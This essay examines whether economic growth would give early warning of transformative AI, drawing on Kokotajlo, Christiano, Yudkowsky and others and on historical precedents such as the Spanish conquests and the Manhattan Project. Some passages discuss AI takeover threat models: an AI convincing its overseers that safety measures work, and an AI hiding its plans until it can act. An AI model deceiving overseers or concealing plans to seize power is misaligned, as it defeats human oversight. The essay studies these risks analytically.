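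History seemed to support gradual acceleration. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output has taken to double since AD 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and the next four took 600, 200, 100 and 40. Each took at least a third as long as the one before, whereas a fast takeoff would skip from doublings of 20 years or more to a doubling in one. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, looked for exceptions, and one case came close. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. He did not count it because output had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period.

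### The point of no return

Kokotajlo nevertheless rejected GDP as a yardstick in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), arguing that forecasters should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return will each come some time after AI acquires a certain set of abilities, and the two sets are different. GDP gives a reliable warning only if growth speeds up well before the point of no return, and Kokotajlo saw no good reason to assume that it would.

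One of his scenarios involves an AI that thinks about as well as a person but costs $10,000 an hour, or about $88 million a year if run continuously. No firm would pay that to replace an accountant, but a government or a political faction might pay it for better strategy. The AI could therefore shift political power long before it became cheap enough to change the economy.

A political or military takeover could happen before AI raises world growth, because firms would first have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. An AI with dangerous goals might not need a takeover at first. Kokotajlo suggested that it would only have to persuade the people in charge that existing safety measures were working. Rival governments might also keep their best systems off the market.

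Kokotajlo accepted that the point of no return could arrive at the same time as faster growth, or years after it. In a later review of the post, however, he wrote that most of the risk lay in scenarios where it came before growth accelerated.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, predicted in a debate with Christiano that world GDP would stay on trend until the world ended abruptly (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). One reason was regulation. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time if approval still took much longer. He also thought that an AI able to hide 95% of its plans would wait to act until it could hide all of them. A small improvement in ability could therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour, without a smaller version of the event happening first.

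Kokotajlo's post did not convince Christiano. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies and so could deploy each generation widely before a substantially better one appeared.

### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's main historical precedent was European expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850.

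A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700 and gave population figures, which are a rough guide to output before industrialisation. They imply these growth rates, in % a year:

| Period | Britain | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Kokotajlo conceded that this weakened the precedent, and that growth in the leading countries is a better measure than global growth. He still thought that by around 1700, when an observer could first have been confident of a new trend, it was too late for others to stop European dominance.

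The Spanish figures support his argument more than the British ones do. Spain conquered the largest American empires in the early sixteenth century, yet its population grew hardly any faster over the next two centuries than over the previous five. Even if the Aztecs had known Spain's growth rate, it would not have helped them foresee the conquest.

Those conquests were also fast. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca empire about a decade later. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) added Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with a modest lead in technology and strategy can occasionally conquer large regions quickly, even if it starts with a minuscule fraction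 of the world's resources.

Critics pointed out that smallpox had devastated the Aztecs before their final defeat. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had won local allies before the epidemic mattered, and that the Black Death had not let small bands of adventurers take over Europe. If the critics are right, the conquests are weaker evidence that a modest technological lead is enough to take power. But the conquests still show that power can change hands without the winner's economy growing faster first.

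### A weapon that cost 0.2% of GDP

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI, because their power came from a research programme. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the United States about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. That was less than 1% of one year's GDP, or about 0.2% of GDP over the four years from 1942. The project was secret, and its spending was too small to stand out in a war economy.

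GDP did not show the effect of nuclear weapons afterwards either. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its real GDP fell by more than a tenth because the government had cut war spending. Christiano himself called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the usual pattern, in which a cruder version of a technology has much of the impact before the better version arrives.

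But companies can sell AI at every stage of its development, unlike an atomic bomb, which has no commercial customers. The bomb is an example of how a decisive military technology can fail to appear in GDP. This precedent is most relevant to AI systems that governments or companies keep secret.

Jones gives an economic reason why AI's harms could arrive before its benefits. Weak links slow the gains from AI, but damage to a single link can cause large losses. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

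In the weak-link formula, losing most of a small input can lower GDP far more than an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP. Suppose payment systems account for 2% of costs and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. As with software, an unlimited free supply would raise GDP by only about 2%. If an attack cut these services to a tenth of their normal level and nothing else changed, GDP would fall by 15%. The same ability in one narrow field could therefore do far more damage than good, and it would not show up in GDP until the attack.

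### Would the money come first?

The main argument for expecting an economic warning is that firms deploy technology when it is profitable. An AI able to overpower governments would probably have predecessors that could do a great deal of ordinary work, and companies would have a strong incentive to sell them.

Whether GDP would give years of warning depends on how fast AI output grows. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily without having a major effect on the economy until it was close to transformative. A reply, evidently by Christiano, treats total output as human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. AI would already have roughly doubled the economy over the four years before that.

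The table applies this to several rates of AI growth and assumes that human output grows by 3% a year. It shows world growth in each of the four years before output first doubles in a single year:

| AI output each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 6% | 10% | 23% | 52% | 119% |
| Grows fivefold | 3% | 4% | 8% | 28% | 49% |
| Grows tenfold | 3% | 3% | 4% | 14% | 26% |

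Only the first row is a slow takeoff. In the last row, growth looks normal until a year or so before the economy doubles.

The reply lists reasons why real progress might be slower than in this model. People and AI may produce more together than separately, and companies cannot build computers as fast as they can copy software. But if most AI systems worked on improving AI, progress could speed up once they did the work of millions of people, rather than billions. The reply raised its author's probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of the increase in cases close to the boundary.

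Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives more support to GDP as a warning. In Epoch's GATE model of automation, the world economy is already growing by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, which is too fast for anyone to overlook. However, the model relies on an assumption about how the share of tasks AI can do rises with computing power. Trammell told Epoch AI that this kind of interpolation "just seems totally made up".

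Figures for 2025 and 2026 partly support the view that money comes first. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that revenue in 2025 rose three- to fourfold at OpenAI (growth of 200% to 300%) and about ninefold at Anthropic (about 800%). These multiples cover most of the range in the table. Anthropic's revenue then tripled in one quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion a year by early May.

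That is only about 0.04% of world output. It would equal everything the world produces today in about seven years if it tripled every year, or in about three and a half if it grew ninefold every year. Both times are probably too short, because growth usually slows as companies get larger. But the calculation shows how an industry could grow from a negligible share of the economy to most of it within a few years.

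According to the reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, the biggest question is probably how much revenue AI will generate before transformative AI. Tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave the matter open. Revenue in 2026 is in the lower range. Investment is much further ahead, at about $840 billion a year in US data centres. This investment is a clear early signal, but anyone who looked only at GDP would have missed most of it, because the boom has barely raised GDP.

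### What else could people watch?

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of AI-driven explosive growth and updates them monthly. In June 2026 it rated seven as neutral, including growth in output and productivity. Three showed mild evidence of a takeoff and two showed strong evidence, but the lab saw no decisive evidence.

The ratings compare each indicator's value in the latest year with the range expected if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A value above 95% of that range counts as strong evidence. An indicator that was already rising long before chatbots existed can therefore earn a high rating just by continuing to rise. This happened with both indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets.

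Labour's share of income, the part that doesn't go to capital, has to fall if machines take over most work. Trammell considers this the most robust of the signs that William Nordhaus proposed for detecting an economic singularity. But the share may fall only once automation is well under way. Trammell compared relying on such figures to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window. Labour's share would also not reveal an AI that hacked or persuaded people without replacing many workers.

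A more forward-looking version follows a single product through its supply chain. Suppose a $5 coffee pays $1 to the café's staff, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers. The suppliers divide their $3 among workers, owners and their own suppliers, and so on down the chain. The fraction of the $5 that ends up with owners is the product's "network-adjusted capital share". At 100%, production could continue without any people. If computer chips approached that level, they could soon drive automation elsewhere. If military drones did, a ruler would need less support from the population. The share for semiconductors has stayed at about half, but figures this detailed appear only every five years.

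Energy use is harder to hide than software, and Trammell recommends it for measuring how fast civilisation is using up the physical resources available to it. On the Stanford tracker, growth in total energy use is near its average and growth in electricity generation is slightly above it. But energy figures miss improvements in efficiency. If a better method lets the same data centre do ten times as much, its electricity use need not change. A single dangerous system might also use too little power to show up in national figures.

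AI revenue figures are available sooner than most official statistics, but they count only what customers pay for. A price war could shrink revenue while use was rising, and a model a company kept for its own research would earn nothing directly. "AI GDP" adjusts for falling prices, but it is already growing by thousands of percent a year, so it is hard to say what further increase would be alarming.

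Research output could give an earlier signal than GDP. Five million AI researchers would increase the world's workforce by just over 0.1%, too little to change GDP much, but they might greatly speed up work on AI. Counts of papers and proofs would have included the Navier–Stokes result immediately, but they do not show which results matter, and companies may not publish the discoveries that most improve their own models.

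Another option is to test which tasks AI can do, but success on separate tasks can mislead. Trammell gave Epoch AI the example of someone who explains an idea by email and then discusses it on a video call. An AI could write the email, but the person would have to study it before the call, so writing it themselves is quicker. Tests would show that AI can do half of the job, even though it hadn't raised productivity. Once AI could handle the call too, it might take over both tasks at once. Trammell therefore expects the economic effects to arrive later and more suddenly than lists of tasks suggest. He is more hopeful about METR's measurements of task length, because there is now enough data to extrapolate from.

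### Laws that wait for a number

The choice of indicator matters most when governments write it into law. In his 2025 post on full automation, Trammell argued that AI might speed up the economy much more than it speeds up legislation. Governments would then respond in time only if they had agreed on their responses beforehand.

Such agreements could also break political deadlocks. People who oppose a universal basic income today might accept one that begins only if capital's share of income passes 80%. Critics who consider strict AI regulation premature might accept rules that take effect only once AI becomes powerful enough. Trammell warned that a badly chosen economic index might not track the capabilities the rules are meant to address.

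Suppose a law tightens controls on AI after any year in which world output grows by more than 10%. If AI output triples every year, as in the first row of the table, the controls begin two years before the year in which the economy doubles. If AI output grows tenfold every year, statisticians publish the figure that triggers the controls after the doubling year has already begun. If people shift their spending to new goods whose output grows slowly, growth might never reach 10%, and the controls would never begin.

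Growth unrelated to AI could also trigger the same law. US GDP grew at an annualized rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns. Under a rule based on quarterly figures, that rebound would have counted as explosive growth.

A trigger works better when it measures the problem that the policy is meant to solve. Capital's share of income is a suitable trigger for a basic income, which is meant to replace lost wages. It would be a poor trigger for controls on AI that can attack computer networks, because such an AI could appear while nearly everyone still had a job. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and SB 1047, a California bill, instead used features of the models, such as the amount of computing used in training. Those thresholds do not depend on GDP, but they become outdated as developers learn to build equally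 capable models with less computing.
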